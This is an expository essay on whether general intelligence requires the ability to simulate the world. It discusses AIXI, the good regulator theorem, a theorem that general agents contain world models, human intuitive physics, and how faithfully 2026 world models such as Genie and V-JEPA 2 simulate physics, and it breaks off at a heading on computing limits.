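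Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the score to tasks that people care about now or might care about in future. That would make it more relevant, but somebody would have to choose the tasks, and the score would lose its main advantage over definitions based on human abilities. Limiting the tasks strictly would also invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

Another objection is that intelligence should include efficiency. Some definitions describe it as making good use of limited time and resources, and by that standard AIXI seems to rely more on brute force than on intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right for comparing achievements, but most of the difficulty in building an intelligent machine is making it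 efficient.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. It plans as if it were outside the world and receiving signals through a cable, like somebody playing a video game.

This matters for any agent with a body. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then suddenly stops for good. It has too little time to learn from experience that it must recharge, so it would need some built-in ability to look after itself. AIXI also can't correctly represent a world that contains another AIXI.

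One natural repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied such an agent and proved that failures people had attributed to AIXI do occur in this framework.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. To make this consistent, they use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. The true universe can then be among the agent's hypotheses, even if it contains other agents of the same type, and the agents can learn to predict one another correctly.

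The change affects the agent's actions as well as its beliefs. Suppose two identical AIs must each choose, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under classical game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other AI does. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it cooperates and gets 3 points instead of 1. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a preference for simpler explanations supports this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

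Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way. The embedded theory solves a technical problem, but it makes the ideal agent depend on a disputed decision theory. It is also no easier to run, because no ordinary computer can answer every question the way a reflective oracle would.

### What a finite mind can leave out

Genewein and colleagues think the theory gives some support to the way companies build AI today. A model trained to predict huge amounts of text has to find compact patterns in the data, which is roughly what Solomonoff's method does with unlimited computation. Adding planning would bring the model closer to AIXI. They say these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

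A high score doesn't strictly require simulation. Leike and Hutter use a version of the score that gives later rewards less and less weight. A program could therefore store AIXI's first few moves in a table, do anything afterwards, and still score almost as well. With ten possible observations per step, a table for 30 steps would need about 10^30 entries, and somebody would have to compute them first. Real agents don't have the resources for either that table or AIXI's simulations, so they need a way to predict what their actions will do with far less memory and computation.

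Agents can save a lot of computation by ignoring whatever doesn't affect their goals. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. AIXI would still run detailed simulations of it before every move, even though an agent that did nothing would receive just as much reward.

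## Does human-level intelligence require simulating the world?

Human-level intelligence does not require the ability to simulate a universe. People have human-level intelligence by definition, and nobody can simulate a universe in their head. An AI could therefore match people at every cognitive task and still be unable to compute a physical world from the laws of physics.

Unlike a person, an AGI would run on a computer, and computers can run simulations. But that ability comes from the hardware and the program, not from general intelligence.

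The weaker claim that an agent needs at least a crude model of its surroundings to handle many different tasks is much more plausible. Craik thought that people reason with such models, and later researchers tried to prove that such an agent must have one.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps a system in order despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the disturbances include the bird's angle of flight and the wind, and the good outcome is a hit. They claimed to show that successful regulation requires making a model, and concluded that the brain must learn by modelling its environment.

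Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than this. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, or how unpredictable they are. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation with two different actions that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by using one action more and the other less. The simplest perfect regulator therefore needs only one action for each situation, and Conant and Ashby call this rule for choosing actions a "model".

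A heating system that runs on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and is off in hot weather follows such a rule. But so does a regulator that never does anything. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) imagines streets that tend to fill with rubbish. Efforts to clean them would only sometimes work, while doing nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable. The idle regulator minimises entropy, so under the theorem it qualifies as a good regulator with a model of the streets.

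Conant and Ashby also conceded that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be perfect without being a model, which contradicts the word "every" in their title. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes Wentworth, who calls the claim "simply false" if making a model is meant in the usual sense, such as working out a system's structure from information about it.

Wentworth's repaired version adds a second stage. The regulator first observes the system and stores a summary, then finds out which task it has to do. If every difference in what it could learn about the system matters for at least one of the possible tasks, the summary has to keep all the relevant information. Someone who drives the same route every day can memorise a list of turns, but a taxi driver who doesn't know where the next passenger is going needs something more like a map.

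In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues count an agent as a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it keeps things within acceptable limits indefinitely, for example by keeping a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can interpret the internal states of any good regulator as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For a very simple device, they might amount to "the temperature is somewhere in the acceptable range".

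### Robots without maps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AI researchers relied far too much on internal descriptions of the world. He wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot just has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

Brooks supported this with robots. One of them, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away from an object, with nearer objects pushing harder. It added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. Two others, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four sensors each, which could detect only whether something was within range. They wandered about, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects at a distance, using a program that fitted on a single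 chip with 256 logic gates.

These robots show that quite lifelike behaviour needs very little internal machinery. But their current sensor readings were nearly always enough to choose the next move. A robot can't sense the results of something it hasn't done yet, so reacting to the present helps less when it must choose between two long courses of action. Brooks did not reject internal representations entirely. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes his later complaint that critics had taken an earlier paper to be "advocating absolutely no representation".

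### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result than Conant and Ashby's. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals that take many steps, anyone who can question it about those goals can work out how its environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states, such as "door open" and "door closed", and the agent can see which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

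A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of completing the repair and of finding an engineer.

The failure rate, δ (delta), measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, though the proof uses only a small selection of them.

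The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it with probability *P*, and an examiner wants to find *P* by questioning the agent. The goal is to push the door 10 times, closing it after each success, with one of two results:

- The agent presses a red button first, and the door then opens at most *k* times.
- The agent presses a blue button first, and the door then opens more than *k* times.

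If *P* is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 openings is about 35%, so a perfect agent presses blue when *k* is 6. The chance of at most 7 is about 62%, so it presses red when *k* is 7. Because the agent switches at 7 out of 10, the examiner estimates *P* as 0.7. The examiner needs only the agent's first action for each value of *k*, so nobody has to push the door.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but it can't be wrong by much, because choosing a very unlikely result would push its success rate below the guaranteed minimum. The examiner can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome until the model is complete.

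Each push counts as two sub-goals (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result), and the button adds one more, so 10 pushes make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error in the estimate of *P* is at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0 and *n* = 51, this is the square root of 0.5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. At depth 5,001 it is 0.01, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. Here are the limits for less reliable agents, again with *P* = 0.5.

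| Depth | Number of pushes | δ = 0 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 (no information) |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

In the last column, even an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent still reveals *P* to within 0.1, provided it maintains that ratio on goals with thousands of steps. For nearly perfect agents, the formula overstates the error.

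### Short-sighted agents

The result depends on goals that take several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that only has to reach a desired state with its next action. Even if the agent always chooses perfectly, an observer cannot use its choices to put limits on any of the environment's probabilities.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons to turn on a light. It has to know which button is more likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. It therefore needs only to rank its actions, which it can do without a model that predicts their effects.

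This partly reconciles Brooks with Richens and colleagues. The robots Tom and Jerry did well without a map because they could choose each move separately. A robot could not reliably compare long plans and handle any new goal its owner gave it without a good deal of information about how its environment works.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried them with goals of different depths. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and the shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and deep goals.

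The agents' experience mattered more than the depth of the questions. For agents with 500 training steps, deeper questions reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because questions can't extract knowledge an agent doesn't have.

The figures are less impressive than they look. For each state and action, the 20 outcome probabilities add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If the published errors are averages over all 20 outcomes, as the description suggests, a model that set every probability to zero would have an error of 0.05. Only the better-trained agents gave a model with a lower error.

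All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked, and it worked better as the agents improved. However, Richens and colleagues built the agents with explicit world models. The method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover a model from behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the more interesting claim, that an agent built without a model will develop one, so only the proof supports that claim.

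### Agents that gamble or can't see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original assumptions. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes showed that an agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, as long as δ is below one half. That limit makes sense, because an agent that knows nothing about the door could choose between red and blue by tossing a coin and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent.

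Randomness makes the estimate worse. With 2,500 pushes, *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the error limit is about 0.02, compared with 0.013 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The second assumption was that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes proved that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no time limit, a blind agent can choose a button and then act at random, and it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. The only hard part is choosing the button, which requires knowing *P*.

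The blind agent could therefore achieve its goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes regards this as a weakness of the set-up. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities, and a penalty for taking too long might also break the proof. The extension is sound, but it is less informative about agents that must navigate a world they can only partly see, including people and robots.

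Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The earlier proof required an agent to be competent at goals such as "at most 7 openings in 10 pushes", which covers 968 different sequences of success and failure. The new proof requires competence only at goals with two alternatives, such as one success or five failures in a row. An agent can therefore be much less general and still reveal a model of its environment.

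### What the model can leave out

Richens and colleagues write that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains essentially all the information required to simulate its environment accurately. "Environment" here means only the states and actions that the agent's goals involve, so the result doesn't support the claim that a general intelligence can simulate the universe. For a warehouse robot, the states might be the positions of shelves and boxes. The theorem doesn't require the robot to know anything about the atoms in the boxes or the street outside.

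The model can also omit rare events. If pushing the door breaks its hinge once in 1,000 times, an agent with δ = 0 and depth 51 could be wrong about that probability by up to 0.006, six times its true value. The agent could therefore treat the hinge as unbreakable and still meet the standard.

The theorem assumes that the agent can return to every state, so it wouldn't apply if a hinge could break beyond repair. Real life is full of irreversible events, and its probabilities change over time. Richens and colleagues expect that becoming a general agent is even harder in more realistic environments, but their proof doesn't cover those environments.

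The agent also does not have to run its model. The theorem shows that an outsider could extract the probabilities from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses them to simulate the future before it acts. AIXI does run its hypotheses forward before every move, but another agent might absorb the same knowledge in training and then respond at once. Zhu likewise treats a policy as able to capture how the world works without explicit modelling.

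The theorem also implies that an agent can't be reliably good at long-range goals in an environment whose behaviour it has been unable to learn. General competence therefore requires knowledge of how things work, but only in the agent's own surroundings and at the level of detail needed for its goals.

### How people predict physical events

People can look at a tower of blocks and judge whether it will fall. In 2013 Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people do this with an "intuitive physics engine", a rough mental version of the software that moves objects in video games. According to *Life and Understanding*, their computer model used existing software for rigid objects to run the same scene several times with random variations. If the tower fell in 7 runs out of 10, for instance, the model would put the chance of a fall at about 70%.

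There is good evidence for this theory. People's predictions match those of noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, according to *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, and deliberately simplified simulations can reproduce people's mistakes. But a program can match people's answers without working as the brain does, and the same paper points out that general rules about how objects behave might match them about as well.

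Other experiments suggest that people often take shortcuts. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites recent studies in which people relied on quick, "good-enough" links between what they saw and how they responded. These links were efficient but inflexible, whereas a simulation should adapt easily when the scene changes. Researchers disagree largely about whether the brain updates the positions of objects moment by moment, like the program for the thrown ball, or reaches an answer more directly.

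People also make systematic errors. Many expect an object that leaves a curved track to keep curving, when it continues in a straight line. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* cites later work that attributes such errors partly to the way experimenters asked the question, and argues that people's predictions are nearly optimal for most purposes. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* found that a simulation of particles could be a reasonable model of people's judgements about liquids, but left open whether people switch to reasoning in words or general principles when a simulation would take too much effort.

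Whichever side is right, humans simulate the world only crudely. *When it all falls down* describes the human simulation as a simplified set of physical laws that produces probable outcomes, for example that a rolling pen will most likely fall off the table but may stop just short. That is enough to catch the pen, and people have general intelligence without a more accurate simulation.

### Why a mind has to simplify

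Even a much larger brain would have to leave out nearly all physical detail. A 250-millilitre glass of water contains about 8 × 10^24 molecules. A machine that took in a billion numbers per second would need about 1.6 billion years to read every molecule's position and velocity. Human senses and working memory handle far less information than that machine, so people think of the water as "nearly full" or "about to spill".

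These simplifications also have the advantage of applying to other cases. Someone who knows that water spills from a tilted glass can predict that it will spill from a tilted jug or bucket, while a list of molecular positions describes one glass at one instant. Which details to keep depends on the task. In Brooks's example, a monkey trying to reach some bananas needs to know where the bananas and boxes are. To find out whether the bananas are rotten, it needs a different description.

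An AI with faster inputs and more memory could simplify less than a person does. It might track every object in a warehouse, while a person would remember only a few.

### Writing a simulator

People can write programs to simulate things they can't picture in detail. No physicist can picture the exact shape of space around two merging black holes, but Frans Pretorius wrote a program to compute it. The programmer has to understand the equations and check the results, but doesn't have to picture the simulated world.

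An AGI could do the same. GPT-6 Astra has already written small simulators for the games in ARC-AGI-3, and a system that matched professional programmers and physicists could write the kinds of simulators they write. It might also work faster, or find a method that gives the same accuracy with fewer operations.

An AGI would still need a computer to run simulations on. If a human team and an AGI start the same climate simulation on identical machines, both runs will finish at the same time. The AGI may even be at a disadvantage, since any processors it uses for its own thinking are not available for the simulation.

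## How faithfully do today's AI world models simulate physical worlds?

The best AI world models of 2026 can generate a room that someone can walk through for about a minute, with water, shadows and rolling balls that mostly look right. They do much worse when a test changes one physical fact, such as an object's mass, and checks whether the outcome changes correctly. These models have learned from recordings how scenes tend to change, and they don't follow stated rules.

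Suppose a hand pushes a cup off a table 75 centimetres high, and the cup leaves the edge at half a metre per second. The cup follows the same rules as the thrown ball, so it falls for 0.39 seconds and lands about 20 centimetres from the table. The three main designs of world model handle this push differently.

### Latent dynamics: predicting a compressed description

A latent-dynamics model compresses what the camera sees into a short code and predicts how the code will change. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent worked this way, and the best-known successors are the Dreamer models. A Dreamer agent would process the push as follows:

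1. An encoder turns the camera image into a code. In DreamerV2, from 2020, the code was 32 symbols, each chosen from 32 possibilities, or 160 bits in all.
2. The model combines the code with its memory of earlier moments and with the action, "push".
3. It predicts the next code. Part of this step is a fixed calculation and part is a random draw, because the cup might slide or tip over.
4. It feeds its prediction back in and repeats, so it can follow the cup to the floor without another camera image.
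5. It estimates a reward for each predicted moment. If broken cups lose points, the agent learns not to push.

During training, a decoder also learns to rebuild the image from the code, which forces the code to keep most of what is visible. Wang and colleagues report that DreamerV3 learned in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft by training on recordings and practising only inside its own world model.

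Some models of this type keep much less information. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only the quantities that matter for planning, according to *World Models*. If the cup had no effect on the score, MuZero would not need to represent its fall.

### Video generation: predicting the pictures

Genie 3 from Google DeepMind and Cosmos from the chipmaker Nvidia predict the images themselves. Genie generates one frame at a time and takes the user's latest input into account. An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip at once, so the user can't intervene halfway through. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the research, described Genie as "more of a language model than a classic video model" in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* (May 2026).

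Many video models use diffusion. To draw the next frame, they start with random noise and remove it in several steps, guided by the previous frames and the action. At 24 frames per second, the cup's fall would take about nine frames. If the cup speeds up correctly as it falls, that is because the model has learned how falling objects look. It doesn't store the cup's height or the strength of gravity as a number. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that Genie has no game engine running in the background, yet when a user bumps into a ball, it starts rolling.

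A drawback of learning from videos is that most don't record which action caused what. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn what usually follows what, from action-conditioned models, which predict the response to a particular action. A passive model could learn that cups near the edge of a table often fall without learning how hard a push it takes. The first Genie partly solved this by inferring a small set of actions from unlabelled videos. Nvidia instead supplies a pretrained model, Cosmos, which developers of robots and cars train further on their own data.

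### V-JEPA 2: predicting an abstract representation

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, also predicts codes instead of images, but never has to turn them back into images. Meta trained it by hiding parts of each video and having it predict an encoder's codes for the missing parts. The model can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact shape of a splash of coffee. It has 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable values) and learned from over a million hours of internet video. Meta then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict the effects of actions.

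To have a robot push the cup, someone would supply a picture of the cup on the floor as the goal. The system converts this picture and the current camera image into representations, predicts the results of many possible arm movements, and picks the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first part of that movement, takes a new camera image and repeats the process. According to Wang and colleagues, planning takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates images.

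The disadvantage is that nobody can watch the predicted fall. The model outputs a list of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a safety engineer couldn't tell whether it had predicted a broken cup or an intact one.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced the first Genie model whose worlds people could explore in real time. In January 2026, Google opened the model to paying US subscribers through a prototype introduced in *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). Genie 4 followed in October.

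| | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 720p (1,280 × 720 pixels) | Not given at launch |
| Frame rate | 24 per second | Not given at launch |
| Consistency | A few minutes, with visual memory of about one minute | Up to two minutes |
| Continuous interaction | A few minutes | About a minute |
| Sound | No | Yes, including speech |

*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the two-minute figure and calls it double Genie 3's limit. The one-minute figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. Neither is longer than the few minutes DeepMind reported for Genie 3 in 2025. Gangwar's comparison probably refers to Project Genie, which capped Genie 3's worlds at 60 seconds. Genie 4 is more realistic than Genie 3, but there is no good evidence that its worlds last longer.

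Genie 3's makers listed five limitations:

- The agent can perform only a narrow range of actions itself.
- The model struggles when several independent agents interact.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.
- Text is often legible only if the user included it in the description of the world.
- Sessions last minutes, not hours.

DeepMind lists most of these limitations for Genie 4 as well, and adds that sound is imperfect and that objects and visual details can drift over time, especially in long sessions or after several complicated changes. Some things have improved quickly, though. In May, Parker-Holder told heise online that moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution were still out of reach, but Genie 4 has the first two.

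Because the range of actions is narrow, the user may have no control for pushing the cup. They can instead type "the cup falls off the table", and Genie 3 will show it happening, but then the user has supplied the outcome and the model only has to illustrate it. In Genie 4 it is even harder to tell where the physics comes from, because a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a complex request into steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. A plausible chain of events may reflect what Gemini has learned about how events usually unfold more than Genie's ability to predict them.

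Memory is another weakness. Suppose the cup breaks, and the user walks into another room and comes back. A conventional simulator keeps a record of the pieces whether or not anyone is looking. A model that relies on its memory of past frames could lose track of the pieces and draw the cup whole again. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute, so this might happen if the user stayed away longer than that. Wang and colleagues describe researchers who tackle a similar problem with doors by storing important events, such as a door opening, in a separate memory.

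Like Genie, some other world models are also fast. Matrix-Game 3.0 generates 720p images at about 40 frames per second and keeps scenes in memory for minutes, and Hunyuan-GameCraft 2.0 reaches 1080p at 60 frames per second. A higher frame rate makes the cup's fall look smoother without making it more accurate.

### Testing the physics

People are poor judges of whether a generated world is accurate. GameNGen, a diffusion model, imitates the video game *Doom*. When people compared short clips from GameNGen with clips of the real game, they picked out the real one only 58–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

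Physics-IQ, which Motamed and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares generated videos with real experiments. They filmed 66 situations involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. A video model gets the beginning of an experiment and must generate the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice. A score of 100 means that the generated videos match the real ones as closely as the two real recordings match each other.

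The best model in the original tests scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, although its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones. Yuan and colleagues later won a 2025 Physics-IQ competition with 62.6 by steering a video generator towards results that V-JEPA 2 could predict more easily. The improvement suggests that some video generators can produce better physics than they usually do.

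Comparing a prediction to a single recording can penalize a model for predicting a reasonable alternative. For example, a pencil balanced on its tip could fall in any direction, but the recording shows only one. A model can also score well because it was trained on many similar events, even if it can't predict what would happen under different conditions.

What-If World tests how faithfully world models simulate physics, using 319 pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with one difference, such as an empty cup and a cup full of sand. The model has to follow both prompts, keep the physics consistent, leave the rest of the scene unchanged and show the right difference in outcome. According to Wang and colleagues, none of the nine models scored above 52% on the pairs, and the best open-source result was 28%. Scores averaged 40.4% for changes in colour or size but only 14.2% for changes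 in mass.

Mass is invisible, so a model has to predict its effects rather than just change how an object looks. Those effects can also be hard to see in a video, which makes scoring harder. The low score for mass is therefore strong evidence of a weakness but an imprecise measure of it.

Neither kind of test works for V-JEPA models, because they don't produce images. Researchers can instead show them a possible and an impossible event and check which produces the larger prediction error. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues found that a V-JEPA model's error was larger for the impossible event 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple scenes in which objects might, for example, vanish behind a screen. On IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes, most models did no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect.

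### WorldArena and real robots

WorldArena tests world models for robotics on 16 measures in six groups: visual quality, motion quality, consistency of content, physics, 3D accuracy and control. Each measure runs from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their simple average, so high scores for visual quality can offset low scores for physics. Two further tests check whether a model is useful for training robots and for predicting how well they will perform.

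*BWM* (2026) describes the Boundless World Model, which came first when the organisers combined all the scores and second on the 16 measures alone. Its input is a picture of the starting scene, the most recent frames and the exact positions the robot arm should move through. It generates the next few frames, adds them to its recent history and continues with the next movements. For the cup, it would receive the gripper's actual path, whereas in DeepMind's robotics demonstration Genie 4 receives a written description of each step.

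The BWM team also tested the model on six tasks with a real robot arm. Robots trained partly on videos generated by BWM succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 53% for robots trained using the best competing world model. When the team ran a robot's control program inside BWM, its simulated success rates across tasks correlated with its real ones at 0.908 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Because there were only six tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99.

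These results are better evidence of useful fidelity than a high score for appearance, because mistakes that matter to the robot lower its success rate. The results apply only to one robot arm and a small set of tasks. BWM's makers specialised it for one robot and environment because they think a model for many robots would be hard to make both accurate and fast.

### What conventional simulators can do

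Wang and colleagues compared 200 works on world models, published up to June 2026, with eight capabilities of conventional simulators. They recorded up to three main topics for each work.

| Capability | What it means for the cup | Share of works |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | The user can set the exact strength and direction of the push | 62.5% |
| Interaction | The hand can push at any moment | 40% |
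| Stability | The broken cup stays broken, and the same push has the same result | 40% |
| Evaluation | Researchers can measure whether the simulation is right | 25.5% |
| Diversity | The scene can have other cups, tables and rooms | 23% |
| State feedback | A program can read off the cup's position and speed | 22.5% |
| Asset construction | The cup is a separate object that the user can edit or replace | 19% |
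| Physics engine | The cup obeys the laws of motion | 17% |

The percentages measure what researchers work on, not what they have achieved. A failed attempt to control a world model would still count towards controllability, and the 17% for physics doesn't measure how accurately world models simulate physics.

A separate, more informative check of the 163 works that built a model covers what users and programs can get out of each model while it runs. At least 87 models allow continuous interaction, 65 report the position of the camera, vehicle or robot, 45 supply sensor data such as distances, and 20 supply rewards or similar signals. Only 6 give readings for other objects or for physical parameters, such as a cup's speed or mass.

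The survey counts only research papers, so it leaves out Genie 2 and Genie 3, which Google described in blog posts. A model without a readout may still get the physics right, since a video could show an object falling correctly without giving its speed, but its errors are much harder to find. An engineer can check whether a conventional simulator conserves energy at every step. With most world models, they would first have to estimate speeds from the images.

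Repeating a run with one thing changed is also difficult. Wang and colleagues found little published evidence on whether world models can restart from the same state with the same random numbers. Random generation doesn't rule out such restarts in principle, but developers would have to provide the controls and measure how much results vary.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the laws of physics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position with almost perfect accuracy.

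Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained model some examples of the forces and trained it further to predict the rest. This should have been easy if the model had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they got a nonsensical one that was nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

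The model apparently relied on many shortcuts that worked for the orbits in its training data. Johannes Kepler's work in the early 1600s had a somewhat similar limitation. He could describe planetary orbits accurately as ellipses, but he had no law of force that would also explain a falling cup.

Liu and colleagues responded to this result in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) by changing the training in three ways. They had the model predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of intervals, and they trained it on slightly inaccurate histories so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

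The third change works because two successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's speed and direction, and Newton's law can then be used to predict its next position. With a long history, the model can fit a curve to the past orbit and extend it without using any law of force.

Transformers can learn something like Newton's law from orbits, but good prediction alone doesn't guarantee that they will. The researchers also helped by building in the assumption that the immediate past is enough to predict what comes next. This is harder to do for a room full of objects, since a world model needs a long memory to retain the fact that a cup next door is broken. A shorter history would make the law of motion easier to find, but it would also make it harder to track objects that are out of sight.

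### World simulators or samplers?

Google DeepMind presents Genie as a step "towards world simulation". Genie 3's scenes remain consistent without an explicit 3D model, which supports this claim to some extent. Waymo uses the technology to simulate rare traffic situations that it could hardly arrange in reality, such as an elephant on the road. Parker-Holder says world models are where language models were in 2021, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

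Wang and colleagues instead call current world models samplers of the patterns in their training data. The problem is how these models handle conditions that differ from the data, not their randomness, since a good simulator can also include chance. As with the thrown ball, a programmer can move the cup to the Moon by changing one number, the strength of gravity, and the fall then takes 0.97 seconds. A video model has no such number. It may slow the fall because the user typed "on the Moon", but nothing guarantees that it will do so by the right amount.

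The sampler description fits the current evidence better. It explains why models can generate convincing videos but struggle with changes in mass, and the orbit experiment shows how a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. But it shouldn't be treated as a permanent limit. Wang and colleagues argue that bigger models and more data can't remove the tension between flexibility and guaranteed physics. This is plausible for guarantees, but the results don't show how accurate a learned model could become.

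Some researchers avoid the choice by combining a world model with a physics engine:

- **OrbiSim** calculates the positions and speeds of objects in one component, then uses a diffusion model to draw the scene.
- **RealWonder** has a physics simulator produce a rough moving picture, which a diffusion model turns into realistic video in four steps.
- **PIN-WM** estimates properties such as mass and friction from images, and training penalises it for motion that breaks the equations of mechanics.

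OrbiSim and PIN-WM are among the six systems that let users look up the state or physical properties of objects. A combined system is the obvious choice for simulating the falling cup, because the equations are simple and exact. The choice is less obvious once the cup hits the floor, because someone has to supply equations for breaking china and splashing coffee, along with the physical properties of the china and coffee. A video model can at least attempt the whole scene, as well as things nobody has equations for, such as the behavior of a frightened cat.

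### What a good score would say about general intelligence

*Genie 3* (Ball and Spencer, 2025) calls world models a key stepping stone to AGI because they could provide an unlimited supply of environments for training AI agents. If that is right, better world models could help developers build an AGI, but it doesn't mean that a world model with a high score is itself close to AGI. A weather program can be highly accurate with no general intelligence, and people don't need such accuracy to be generally intelligent.

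A high score on What-If World would reveal more about a model than a realistic video does, because it would show that the model can predict the effects of changes it may not have seen. But it would be evidence of only one kind of reasoning, about physical events that a short video can show. The most relevant evidence for general intelligence would be an agent's success at unfamiliar tasks using its world model. GPT-6 Astra did this on a small scale with its programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

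## How much computation would simulating a universe take?

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that simulating the whole history of the observable universe (the part whose light has had time to reach us) on a quantum computer would take at least about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits of memory. The fastest supercomputer of 2026 would need about 10^94 years to perform that many operations. Matching the abilities of a human brain probably takes less than a thousandth of that supercomputer's power, so an AI could reach the human level on hardware far too weak to simulate a universe.

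Between these extremes, the cost depends mostly on how much the simulation leaves out.

### The largest computers of 2026

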